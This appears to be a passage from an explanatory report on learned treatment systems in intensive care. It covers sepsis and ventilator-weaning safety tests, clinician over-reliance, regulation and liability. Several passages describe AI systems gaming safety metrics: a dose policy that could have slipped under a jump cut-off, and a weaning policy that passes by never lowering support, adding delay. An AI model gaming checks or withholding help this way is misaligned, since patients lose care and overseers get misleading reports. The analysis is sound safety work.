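Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, although the retrained system's rate is still almost three times the clinicians' and no number defines "close to". The cut-off also misses some large jumps. The midpoint of the lowest non-zero dose level is 0.04 and that of the highest is 0.786, so a jump between them is 0.746, which is just too small for the test to count or the training to penalise. The retrained system could therefore have improved its score by recommending the lowest non-zero dose before jumping to the highest. There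 is no evidence of this, and repeating the count with a cut-off of 0.7 would show whether it happened.

The original system in this study made sudden changes in about 12 times as many patients as clinicians did, while the AI Clinician looked slightly safer than clinicians in the four scenarios. These are different systems, but anyone who calls a learned policy "safer than doctors" has to say which dangers were tested. Festor and colleagues name others that they did not test, such as giving a large dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure. Jia and colleagues' safety case covers sudden changes in detail and leaves the other five hazards, and all fluid treatment, for later.

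### An illustration: four dangerous acts in weaning

The same method could work for ventilators. The list below is invented for illustration, and no panel of doctors has approved it. The limits in the list come from criteria and rules described earlier.

| Dangerous act | Test |
|---|---|
| Lowering support while the breathing rate is above 35 a minute and oxygen saturation is below 90% | Find every such moment in past records and count how often the system would lower support, and how often staff did |
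| Lowering support while the patient takes fewer than 15 breaths a minute, each under 300 ml | Simulate 12 breaths of 280 ml on an artificial lung, with a range of carbon dioxide readings, and check that support never falls |
| Rating a patient as ready for extubation while she needs more than 50% oxygen | Take records that the system rates as ready, change the oxygen setting to 60% and then 100%, and check that the rating changes |
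| Lowering support with no carbon dioxide reading | Disconnect the sensor at several levels of support and check that support does not fall |

SmartCare's 2011 rules would fail the second test, because they can wrongly classify slow, small breaths as hyperventilation. The York network would fail the third, because it can rate a patient on 100% oxygen as ready. Finding these faults did not require knowing the best moment to wean a patient.

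When monitoring stops, SmartCare keeps the last setting, so it would pass the fourth test even if that setting was already too low. Detecting this problem would require a fifth test.

The first act does not cover a patient breathing 40 times a minute with a saturation of 91%, although she may be exhausted. Replacing "and" with "or" in its wording would include her, along with patients who breathe fast only because they are frightened. The panel would also have to decide how long the readings must last, so that a cough or a slipped oxygen probe does not count.

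Past records may contain only a few hundred moments that fit the first act. As with the patients in ACTiVE, finding no failures in so few cases would not rule out rare failures. Engineers can repeat the situation on an artificial lung as often as they like, but only in forms they have thought of.

### A ventilator that never weans

Every entry on the weaning list is about giving too little support or declaring a patient ready too soon, so a ventilator that never lowered support and never rated anyone as ready would pass all four tests. The sepsis list is better balanced, because a system that always withheld treatment would fail scenarios A and C, and one that always gave the maximum would fail B and D.

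Adding penalties or blocks for these acts could make a learned system wean patients more slowly, because each one leaves fewer chances to lower support and none rewards progress. A developer could then report fewer dangerous acts while patients spent longer on the ventilator.

Doctors would struggle to agree on a fifth dangerous decision to cover delay, such as "no breathing trial within 24 hours of the patient meeting the readiness criteria", because they disagree about those criteria and some patients have good reasons to wait. A panel might agree that five days is too long for a patient with no such reason, but a system that made everyone wait four days would still pass the test.

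Delay also builds up from steps that no doctor would call dangerous individually, such as a four-hour wait before lowering support. Going from 15 to 7 cmH2O in steps of 2 takes four reductions. If the wait before each one is four hours instead of half an hour, the patient reaches 7 cmH2O in 16 hours instead of two, and may miss that day's chance of extubation.

Delay is therefore easier to measure across a group of patients than to define as a forbidden act. Researchers could run the system silently and give every eligible patient a daily breathing trial, whether or not the system or the staff thought the patient was ready. They could then count the patients who passed while the system was advising continued support, and measure how many days later the system would have tested them. A developer could report both figures beside the count of dangerous acts, to show whether a system had reduced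 delay by committing more dangerous acts, or the reverse.

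## How intensive care doctors respond to AI advice

Every few weeks Tom Lawton, the Bradford intensive care consultant, tries an automated weaning system on a patient. He has never left it on for more than four hours. Sooner or later, he told the University of York, the system does something that makes no sense to him and cannot explain its decision, so he turns it off. (The university's article does not name the product.)

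When Lawton turns the system off, he may be protecting a tiring patient from a ventilator that is lowering support too fast, or he may be delaying her weaning when the ventilator has correctly detected that she can manage with less. Turning it off also makes it harder to tell which is true, because nobody sees what it would have done next.

Trust is a clinician's willingness to rely on a system. It is warranted only if the system is reliable for that task and that patient, and the clinician has good reason to think so. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* similarly argues that people need to understand what a system can and cannot do, which is different from trusting it more. Clinicians who trust a system too much may follow wrong advice, or do nothing because it has raised no alarm, and those who trust it too little reject good advice. A safety case that relies on clinicians to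 catch a system's mistakes needs evidence about both kinds of error, and most of that evidence comes from experiments on sepsis.

### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, for a total of 228 simulated trials. A screen then displayed an AI recommendation, and the physician could change the doses.

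The researchers told the physicians that the AI had performed well on past records but had not yet been tested on current patients, but they had actually written the recommendations themselves. Each physician received six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were unsafe. The unsafe ones advised far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. One, for example, advised a very large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected heart valves and raised blood pressure.

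Finally, each doctor said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically. This question separates doctors who only prefer another dose from those who think the patient is in danger.

| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Physician wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
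| Average change in noradrenaline dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, that 92% of clinicians "rejected" unsafe advice, because it also counts physicians who would not have stopped the advice but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that the senior would most likely have rejected it. This is plausible, but no senior was present to give an opinion.

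Physicians stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Of the other 13, they asked for help with about 7 and let about 6 through. They asked for help in about half of these 13 cases, no more often than with unsafe advice in general. Many (40%) already wanted a second opinion before they had seen any advice, so they do not seem to have asked for help specifically in the cases that needed it. Junior physicians asked much more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). A hospital that relies on physicians asking for help needs a senior doctor available whenever a junior uses the system.

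The nurse also challenged each physician once after an unsafe recommendation, making up to three scripted attempts to change their mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both juniors, switched from stopping the advice to accepting it.

Clinicians would probably catch fewer unsafe recommendations in practice than in the study. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the 83% figure. The physicians were also under no time pressure and had already chosen their own dose to compare with the AI's. Even a recommendation that a physician stopped could still influence the dose they gave. Physicians changed their noradrenaline doses more after unsafe advice, and there was no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice in how far they moved towards the AI's dose, measured as a fraction of the gap between the two doses.

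The 29% is also hard to interpret because "safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme. The physicians' own first doses varied widely for the same patient, so some may have had reasonable grounds for stopping a safe recommendation. No group in the experiment received the same advice from a colleague, so we cannot tell how much of the rejection was distrust of a machine. Staff do not always follow human instructions either. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* (2024), a field study of nurses and respiratory therapists, describes uncertainty as one of the barriers to following a standard weaning protocol.

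### When dangerous advice is rare

A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, and no hospital would use a system that unsafe. Suppose instead that 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, and that doctors stop safe and unsafe advice at the same rates as in the simulation.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 17 | 284 | 301 |
| Allowed | 3 | 696 | 699 |
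| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Doctors let about 3 unsafe recommendations through and stop about 284 safe ones. Fewer than 6% of the recommendations they stop here are unsafe, compared with 59% in the simulation, although the doctors are equally good at telling safe advice from unsafe in both cases.

A needless stop delays weaning. If each delay lasted an hour, the 284 needless stops would add about 12 patient-days of ventilation to prevent 17 dangerous reductions in support. Many doctors would accept that trade-off. But the rates might change. A doctor who learns that 17 of every 18 stops were unnecessary may start to accept more advice, including dangerous advice, or may stop using the system.

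A fixed rule can block extreme doses, so doctors are more useful for catching advice that is within normal limits but wrong for the patient, such as a moderate dose of fluid for someone with a failing heart. The simulation did not test how well doctors catch such advice.

### Did the explanations help?

Lawton complains that his weaning system cannot explain its decisions. He prefers the York network, which predicts readiness for extubation an hour ahead, giving him time to check, and lists the factors behind each prediction. He says these features make him far more likely to trust it. His trust would be better justified only if they helped him tell good predictions from bad ones.

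In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in the simulated ward. They had usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the 38 physicians. Next to each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations: how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, how it would change the predicted risk of death, which five measurements mattered most, and which three past cases had most influenced the system.

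Physicians fixated on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 19 people. Festor and colleagues also report that physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice. Physicians probably recognised unsafe advice mainly because the recommended dose was so far from their own.

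This is weak evidence against explanations in general. Nagendran and colleagues showed the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so an unsafe recommendation never came with a visibly worse explanation. They also included no group without explanations, and they say the study was too small to settle the question.

In Nagendran and colleagues' study, physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. Doctors saying that explanations help is therefore poor evidence that they do. The paper also cites an experiment outside medicine in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. If doctors respond the same way, adding explanations to a weaning system could increase their trust in its bad advice as well as its good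 advice.

### Ordinary bad advice in difficult cases

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested advice that was often poor but not absurd. Their system finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the treatment that had the lowest death rate. In an off-policy evaluation on 6,928 patients, it scored better than the original clinicians overall. Its advantage disappeared when a patient had abnormal results in many organ systems or when the plausible treatments differed greatly, which are the cases where doctors are most likely to want help.

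The researchers then recruited 228 critical care physicians in the United States for an online experiment with six difficult cases. Each physician treated four to six of the cases, choosing from 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressors. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive one of three kinds of advice, and withheld it in one case for comparison.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
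|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than if they had always followed it. It is less clear that the advice helped them, because their score of 56.3% was not significantly higher than the 47.1% for decisions made without AI (P = 0.077). It was significantly higher only than the 42.9% for physicians who saw options to avoid.

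"Optimal" here means that a treatment received the top score from a panel of five critical care specialists. Without seeing the AI's advice, they rated every option on a scale from most likely to harm the patient to most likely to help. In each case, between one and four options received the top score and at least three were rated as somewhat likely to help, so a choice that missed the top score could still be good treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues call the ratings an imperfect proxy for survival. Another panel might have scored the options differently, since physicians without AI chose, as a group, an average of almost eight different treatments per case.

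The single recommendation led to some over-reliance. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But many who received poor advice seem to have adjusted it, for example by accepting the fluid recommendation and changing the vasopressor. These slightly changed plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans that differed more from the advice.

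Adjusting bad advice works only if a good plan is close to it. Six cases are too few to show how often that happens. It did not happen with the extreme doses in the simulated ward, where even a compromise dose could have harmed the patient. The effect also depended on the form of the advice. Physicians who were shown several options to consider picked one of them in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without AI. The increase was not significantly smaller when the options were poor, and some of these physicians complained that the recommendations conflicted. Physicians who were shown options to avoid tended to avoid them even when one was a good treatment.

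Clinicians also adjusted the AI's advice in an earlier experiment, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), in which 24 intensive care clinicians made decisions with a version of the AI Clinician. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Assistance of AI in the decision-making process of clinicians* (2023), most accepted parts of its recommendations, although the researchers had expected them either to let the AI decide or to ignore it. A study that records only whether clinicians followed or rejected the advice would miss this partial acceptance.

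*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a planned "Clinician Turing Test", in which 350 clinicians will try to tell an AI's treatment recommendations from real clinicians' decisions. If they consistently cannot, the researchers would count this as a strong early sign of safety. But it would show only that the AI's advice looks like normal care, which is a modest standard given that physicians working alone chose the panel's best treatment less than half the time.

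### A misleading number

Nurses do much of the monitoring in intensive care, and they may be more easily misled. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. In some cases they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

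*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Participants did well if they showed high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

A fall of more than 100% is possible because the score measures how well participants separated the two kinds of patient. Suppose that without AI they rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients on average, a gap of 4 points. If the gap shrinks to zero, performance is 100% worse. At 120% worse, the gap is −0.8, so participants worry more about the patients who are safe than about the emergencies.

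The misleading predictions made participants perform worse even in cases they handled easily on their own, and the highlighted data did not prevent this. Rayo says the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, overwhelmed any effect of the notes. This experiment is stronger evidence against relying on explanations than the eye-tracking study because it compared predictions with and without explanations.

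The participants were nearly all students, so the effect may be a different size in experienced intensive care nurses, although the researchers adjusted for clinical experience. They also judged risk, whereas the physicians in the simulated ward chose a dose and had committed to one before they saw the AI's. Asking clinicians to record their own judgment first might therefore protect them, but no experiment described here compared recording it before and after seeing the AI's advice. A hospital could test this with a weaning system that displays "ready for extubation" by having half the staff record their own assessment before the message appears.

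### When nobody is asked

In all these experiments, clinicians faced a decision and had to respond to it, whereas a closed-loop weaning ventilator changes the level of support automatically. In the Melbourne trial, SmartCare adjusted the pressure 34 times in a typical patient, and nobody had to approve the changes.

The 83% from the simulated ward therefore cannot be used without adjustment in a safety case for such a ventilator. If a nurse looked at one in ten changes and stopped 83% of the unsafe ones she saw, about 18 of 20 unsafe changes would go ahead. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because staff can also notice a bad change by its effect on the patient, and the ventilator restores support when it detects fast breathing. The calculation is most relevant when the readings look acceptable but the patient is unwell, as when morphine slows the patient's breathing.

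Some failures also produce no change for anyone to question. In their trial of SmartCare, Taniguchi and colleagues found that faulty carbon dioxide cables on two of the six ventilators had prevented the system from lowering support, so staff had to notice that support was not falling.

For *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses*, Buehler, Herling and colleagues (2021) fitted 28 nurses in Zurich with eye-tracking glasses for about an hour each during routine care of a patient on INTELLiVENT-ASV. The nurses spent a median of 13% of the time looking at the ventilator. They looked mostly at the settings and familiar numbers, such as breath size and breathing rate, and little at the two panels that show what the automation is doing. Nurses with more than a year's experience of the system looked at its oxygen panel for longer.

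The familiar numbers may well be the right ones to watch, since they show how the patient is breathing whether a clinician or the automation chose the settings. But a nurse who ignores the automation's own panels may not know what it is meant to be doing, or that it has stopped doing it. The study cannot show whether this matters, because it did not compare automated with ordinary ventilation and no emergency occurred during the recordings.

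The same nurses gave the system's safety a middling score of around 3 out of 7, but rated their intention to keep using it at 7. It was the default mode in their unit, so they had little choice about using it. Their intention to keep using it is therefore weak evidence that they trusted it, and neither acceptance nor trust shows that the trust is warranted. *Comparative analysis of fully automated vs. conventional ventilation in postoperative cardiac surgery* (van Haren, Nabben and colleagues, 2025) found that nurses rated INTELLiVENT-ASV 8.0 out of 10 and conventional ventilation 7.0. They adjusted the automated ventilation by hand 0.7 times an hour, compared with 1.9 for conventional ventilation, while critical alarms were equally common, at almost six an hour. Fewer adjustments could mean that the ventilator worked well or that staff were less likely to intervene when they should have.

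Clinicians vary greatly in how often they switch such systems off. In ACTiVE, the automated group spent 96% of patient hours in the automated mode, but staff were following a trial protocol. *Liberation from invasive mechanical ventilation* (2025), a nationwide survey, found that only 3% to 9% of intensive care units regularly used closed-loop ventilation, depending on the stage of weaning. Neither figure measures how often clinicians were right to override or avoid the systems.

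A hospital could use ventilator records to check whether doctors were right to override the system. Suppose Lawton switches it off because it has lowered a patient's pressure support to 9 cmH2O, and he returns her to 13. If his team lowers it to 9 again two hours later and she copes, the override was probably unnecessary, although she may have recovered in between. If she struggles, he was probably right. A few hundred such cases would show how often experienced doctors reject good decisions, and whether certain situations lead to most of the system's bad decisions.

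Intensive care staff want to keep control of treatment. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, interviewed 61 intensive care clinicians and surveyed 19 data scientists. Both groups favoured full automation for monitoring patients but wanted humans to lead in prescribing treatment. An automated weaning ventilator both monitors the patient and adjusts treatment. Bienefeld and colleagues argue that human control requires a system that staff can understand, predict and influence. If a system lacks those qualities but is at least as reliable as people, they suggest considering full automation, because a supervisor who cannot understand the system adds little safety.

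Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that clinicians cannot be the failsafe for AI, because they would have to reliably catch a complex system's errors while caring for patients. Staffing affects how serious this problem is. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* points out that oversight requires someone with the time and standing to exercise it, which makes the number of nurses a safety control. A ventilator that reduces manual work could lead a hospital to give each nurse more patients, which would remove the supervision that the ventilator's safety case depends on.

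### Forgetting how to wean by hand

Supervision also requires skill, which automation may erode. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes how some younger pilots came to depend on the autopilot and lacked the skill and confidence to fly manually. In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study across 24 countries, intensive care nurses described a smaller loss of skill. They used to calculate noradrenaline doses every hour, but since computers took over, one of them had partly forgotten how to do it quickly.

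Automation can also make up for skills that staff never had. *Closed-Loop Versus Conventional Mechanical Ventilation in COVID-19 ARDS* suggests that closed-loop ventilation lets inexperienced staff protect patients' lungs without exhaustive training. This could save lives during a pandemic, when there are too few experts. But those staff would be the least able to notice a fault or take over from the ventilator.

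Restrictions on which patients can be weaned automatically could make the problem worse. If SmartCare weans the straightforward patients, nurses get less practice on them and must still wean the difficult ones by hand.

None of these studies measured whether staff who use automated weaning become worse at weaning patients without it. A unit could test this by having its nurses wean a simulated patient by hand before it introduces the system, and again a year later. The second test should include a ventilator that has stopped lowering support without alerting anyone.

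## Who approves an automated weaning system and who answers for its errors

Regulators have to approve or reject a ventilator for sale before anyone knows how well hospital staff will supervise it. Suppose a company has built one that uses a policy learned from patient records. It lowers pressure support by itself, runs a breathing trial when the policy rates the patient as strong enough, and then displays "ready for extubation". A clinician still removes the tube. The company wants to sell the ventilator in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom at the end of 2026.

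### United States: testing against a target

The FDA's closed-loop guidance covers ventilators that adjust their own settings in response to blood oxygen or exhaled carbon dioxide. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can satisfy the law in another way. A manufacturer that follows it lists hazards arising from the patient, the device and its users, as well as differences between how clinicians and the device make decisions. For example, doctors might examine the whole patient while the device uses one measurement. The list for the imagined ventilator would include the strength of the patient's cough, which the ventilator does not measure.

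The FDA wants manufacturers to establish how closely a sensor's reading follows the quantity that matters. This is a problem for weaning because exhaled carbon dioxide averaged 10 mmHg below the blood level in SmartCare patients. If a sensor fails, the device should detect the fault, switch to a fallback mode and tell staff why. The fallback must not interfere with a clinician taking over, and its design should allow for the time people need to react. For example, a fallback that relies on a nurse arriving in ten minutes is inadequate if the patient could be in danger within five.

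A closed-loop device can also hide a patient's decline by giving more and more treatment to keep a reading normal, so the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds. The FDA therefore recommends that the device display how much treatment it is giving and has given.

The FDA suggests testing the controller with measures such as response time, overshoot and distance from the target. If a clinician sets an oxygen saturation target of 94%, engineers can lower a simulated patient's saturation to 88% and time the recovery. But all these measures need a target. The imagined ventilator has to decide whether to reduce support from 12 to 10 cmH2O this morning, and engineers cannot measure how far that decision is from the correct one.

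The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether a device chooses its own treatment goals, and to validate that it is safe and effective in use. Both requests are right for a weaning policy, but the guidance contains no specific recommendations for clinical studies and few for machine learning. The manufacturer would describe its model and training data, explain how its training patients resemble the patients the device is intended for, and discuss its test plan with the FDA.

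The FDA gives more specific advice for rule-based systems. It recommends examining the clinical evidence behind each rule and checking whether the device applies the rule differently from the studies that supported it. Its example is a device that adjusts a drug dose more often than once an hour, the interval researchers used. SmartCare would face the same question because it adjusts support far more often than nurses do. A learned policy has no written rules to trace back to a study.

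If the instructions rely on users to notice an unsafe condition and intervene, the FDA wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. This ventilator changes support without anyone's approval, so it would not be enough to show that physicians catch unsafe advice when they have to respond to each recommendation.

### Could the company sell the advice alone?

The company might remove the closed loop and sell only the "ready for extubation" message, hoping to avoid device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concerns a US law of 2016 that excludes some advisory software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

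- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors.
- It works from medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a clinician's judgment without directing it.
- It lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA's 2022 interpretation of these criteria added conditions that the law did not contain. In the corrected guidance of January 29, the FDA (2026) says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

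The readiness message would probably still count as a device. The FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, and its examples of devices include software that uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect that a patient is deteriorating. The York network also uses hourly records, so it would probably fail the first criterion.

It might also fail the fourth criterion. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet it, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The York network gives one hour of notice, which might not be enough, since the FDA counts a prediction of heart trouble within 24 hours as a device function.

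Allowing single recommendations also assumes that somebody can tell when only one option is appropriate. When a patient has just passed a breathing trial but remains drowsy, one specialist may extubate and another may wait a day. Displaying only "extubate" hides that disagreement, but displaying both options doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

### Retraining the model after approval

A company that sells a learned system will want to retrain it as new records arrive. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), whose current version dates from August 2025, describes how to get approval for such changes in advance and lists ventilator settings software among its example scenarios. A predetermined change control plan contains a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their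 benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each.

This works well when the correct answers are known. If a company retrains software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays, specialists can label a new set of images, and the protocol can require the new version to find at least as many as the old one. But if a retrained ventilator rates patients as ready six hours earlier than the old version did, the change could be an improvement or a hazard, and the protocol has to specify in advance how the company will determine which.

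The ventilator would also affect its own training data. If doctors tend to extubate when the message appears, their decisions will closely match the message in later records, even if it comes too early. A company that tested each version against recent extubations could measure rising accuracy while patients did no better. One safeguard would be to keep some hospitals, or some randomly chosen patients, on ordinary weaning and judge each new version by reintubations and days on the ventilator.

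### European Union: two sets of rules

The imagined ventilator would probably be in class III, the highest risk class, under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Rule 22 of Annex VIII places treatment devices in this class if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. An independent certifier, called a notified body, would review the evidence, and the company would normally have to run a clinical investigation.

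The company would also have to manage risks throughout the device's life and limit the danger from any single fault, such as a failed sensor. After release, it would report serious incidents and update a safety report at least once a year.

The Regulation requires that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, given the generally acknowledged state of the art. For weaning, the state of the art includes both pressure support trials and T-piece trials, and extubation failure rates range from about 5% to more than 20% across units. A company could choose a comparison that favours its product, and the notified body would have to decide whether the comparison was fair.

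The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI that is part of a medical device requiring review by a notified body. The company would have to check its training data for gaps, build in automatic logs, and design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. Hospitals would have to assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene. In a safe state, the ventilator has to keep supporting the patient at a level they can tolerate, which may not be the last level the policy chose.

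A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties until August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices, including the ventilator. The duties apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as screening job applicants or triaging emergency patients. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating medical AI mainly through device law, so the duties may take a different form for ventilators.

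The AI Act would also require the company to state its system's accuracy in the instructions. The company could report that the classifications matched the records 86% of the time, as Jia and colleagues did for the York network. A hospital could easily mistake this figure for the proportion of patients who were truly ready.

### United Kingdom: two safety cases

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The NHS in England also has two standards for health IT, including IT that is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the system. A ventilator that exchanges data with a hospital's record system would probably fall under both.

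Each standard requires the organisation to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report, the kind of argument that the York and Bradford researchers began for their network. A Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work. DCB0160 matters particularly for weaning because the hospital has to consider its own setting. For example, the manufacturer may have assumed one nurse per patient when the hospital has one for every three.

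Neither standard sets out how a ventilator should respond to a lost carbon dioxide signal. The organisation would record that hazard in the log, with whatever safeguard it chose. Each organisation also defines its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standards therefore do not depend on there being a correct moment to wean, but a hospital still has to decide how many extra reintubations it would accept for each day of ventilation avoided. Lawton told the University of York that developers often arrive with an autonomous system but no safety case, and go away to get one when he asks for it.

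| | FDA closed-loop guidance | EU device law and AI Act | NHS standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Hazards from patient, device and user | Risk management throughout the device's life | Hazard logs by manufacturer and hospital |
| Sensor failure | Detect the fault and respond safely | Limit the danger from a single fault | An entry in the hazard log |
| Safe fallback | A tested fallback mode that staff can take over from | A way to stop in a safe state | An entry in the hazard log |
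| Human oversight | Tests of whether users notice problems and intervene | Trained staff with authority to override | A clinician oversees the safety work, not each treatment decision |
| After release | Logs that support incident reports | Serious incident reports and a regular safety report | Continued monitoring and an updated hazard log |

British rules may change soon. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) reports that the MHRA is reviewing the regulation of AI in healthcare, including how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians.

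### What incident reports would miss

Incident reports and recalls work best for visible faults. Once Taniguchi and colleagues had found their faulty carbon dioxide cables, they could replace them, and a manufacturer could recall a bad batch. If a policy recommends extubation slightly too early, there is no broken part to find, only some patients who go back on the ventilator. At least one in ten extubated patients do so anyway, so staff have little reason to blame the machine.

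Suppose a hospital extubates 200 patients a year and 12% normally need the tube put back. If a new ventilator raises this to 15%, the hospital should expect 30 failures a year instead of 24. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, since the standard deviation is between 4 and 5. Across 50 such hospitals, the expected number of failures would rise from 1,200 to 1,500, with a standard deviation of about 33. The change would be obvious, provided the patients were no sicker than before.

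A manufacturer could therefore detect a problem that no hospital could see, but only if it collects the outcome of every extubation, not just those that staff report. It would also need data on time spent on the ventilator to detect delays.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers check recalls and incident reports for any existing device they build into a closed loop. An oxygen monitor that is accurate enough for a nurse to use may not be accurate enough to control a ventilator, because a nurse can see when the probe has slipped and disregard the reading.

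### One harmful extubation

Suppose an English hospital uses the imagined ventilator for the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia. At 6 am on day 9 she passes an automatic breathing trial, and the screen shows "ready for extubation". A junior doctor checks her oxygen and breathing rate, which are good, and removes the tube without testing her cough, which is weak. By 10 am secretions have blocked part of her lungs and she is exhausted. The team takes several minutes to replace the tube, and the lack of oxygen damages her brain. Investigators later find that few patients in the training data were over 65.

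According to Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*, English courts apply the Bolam test, which compares what a doctor did with what responsible members of her profession might have done. Published weaning criteria include an adequate cough, so a junior doctor who extubates without testing the cough is in a weak position. Doctors disagree about when to wean, which makes the automated system hard to validate. But if she had tested the cough and found it adequate, that disagreement could help her, because some responsible doctors would have extubated and others would have waited.

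The family would also have to show that the mistake caused the injury. This would be difficult because 10–20% of patients who meet every criterion still fail extubation, and nobody can observe what would have happened on day 10.

An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the hospital would probably pay the damages. The hospital also owes the patient its own duty of care, and the family could argue that it trained its staff badly, or that it let the ventilator signal that the patient was ready to come off it at 6 am, when nobody skilled at replacing a breathing tube was nearby.

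In a defective product claim against the manufacturer, the family would not have to prove that the company was careless. They would have to prove a defect, which is difficult when the ventilator did what its designers intended and many doctors would have agreed with its message. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, describe further obstacles in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product. Courts assess a defect as of the time of supply, so later updates are not relevant, and producers can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of knowledge.

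The imagined ventilator is hardware, so the exclusion of software would matter less than for a program like the York network. But if the company installed the faulty policy in an update a year after the sale, the family might still have no product claim. They could sue the company for negligence, but they would then have to prove it was careless.

Lawton and colleagues think a claimant could conceivably sue a regulator such as the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, but would struggle to show that it owed the individual patient a duty of care. Regulators approve a device for a group of patients, and a device that benefits the group can still harm one of its members.

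A new EU Product Liability Directive, which member states have to adopt by December 9, 2026, will make claims against manufacturers easier. Medical Protection explains that it covers software, updates and systems that continue to learn after sale. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it as long as it is at least probable. Medical Protection expects the Directive to apply in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

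### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton and colleagues argue that the doctor is the easiest person to sue, because a negligence claim against her needs less evidence than a claim against the software company, and her employer can pay. They compare her to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a machine, because she absorbs liability for a recommendation whose reasoning she cannot see and whose design she did not control. If she follows bad advice, she may be negligent. If she rejects good advice and the patient is harmed, a lawyer can use the system's recommendation as evidence against her.

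The doctor may be able to recover some of the money from the software company under a 1978 law on shared liability, but she would first have to show that the company was also liable. Its contract may also exclude such claims. Even if the hospital pays everything, the payment depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in an incident can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Learning from a mistake helps some of them recover, but they cannot learn much from an error that nobody can explain.

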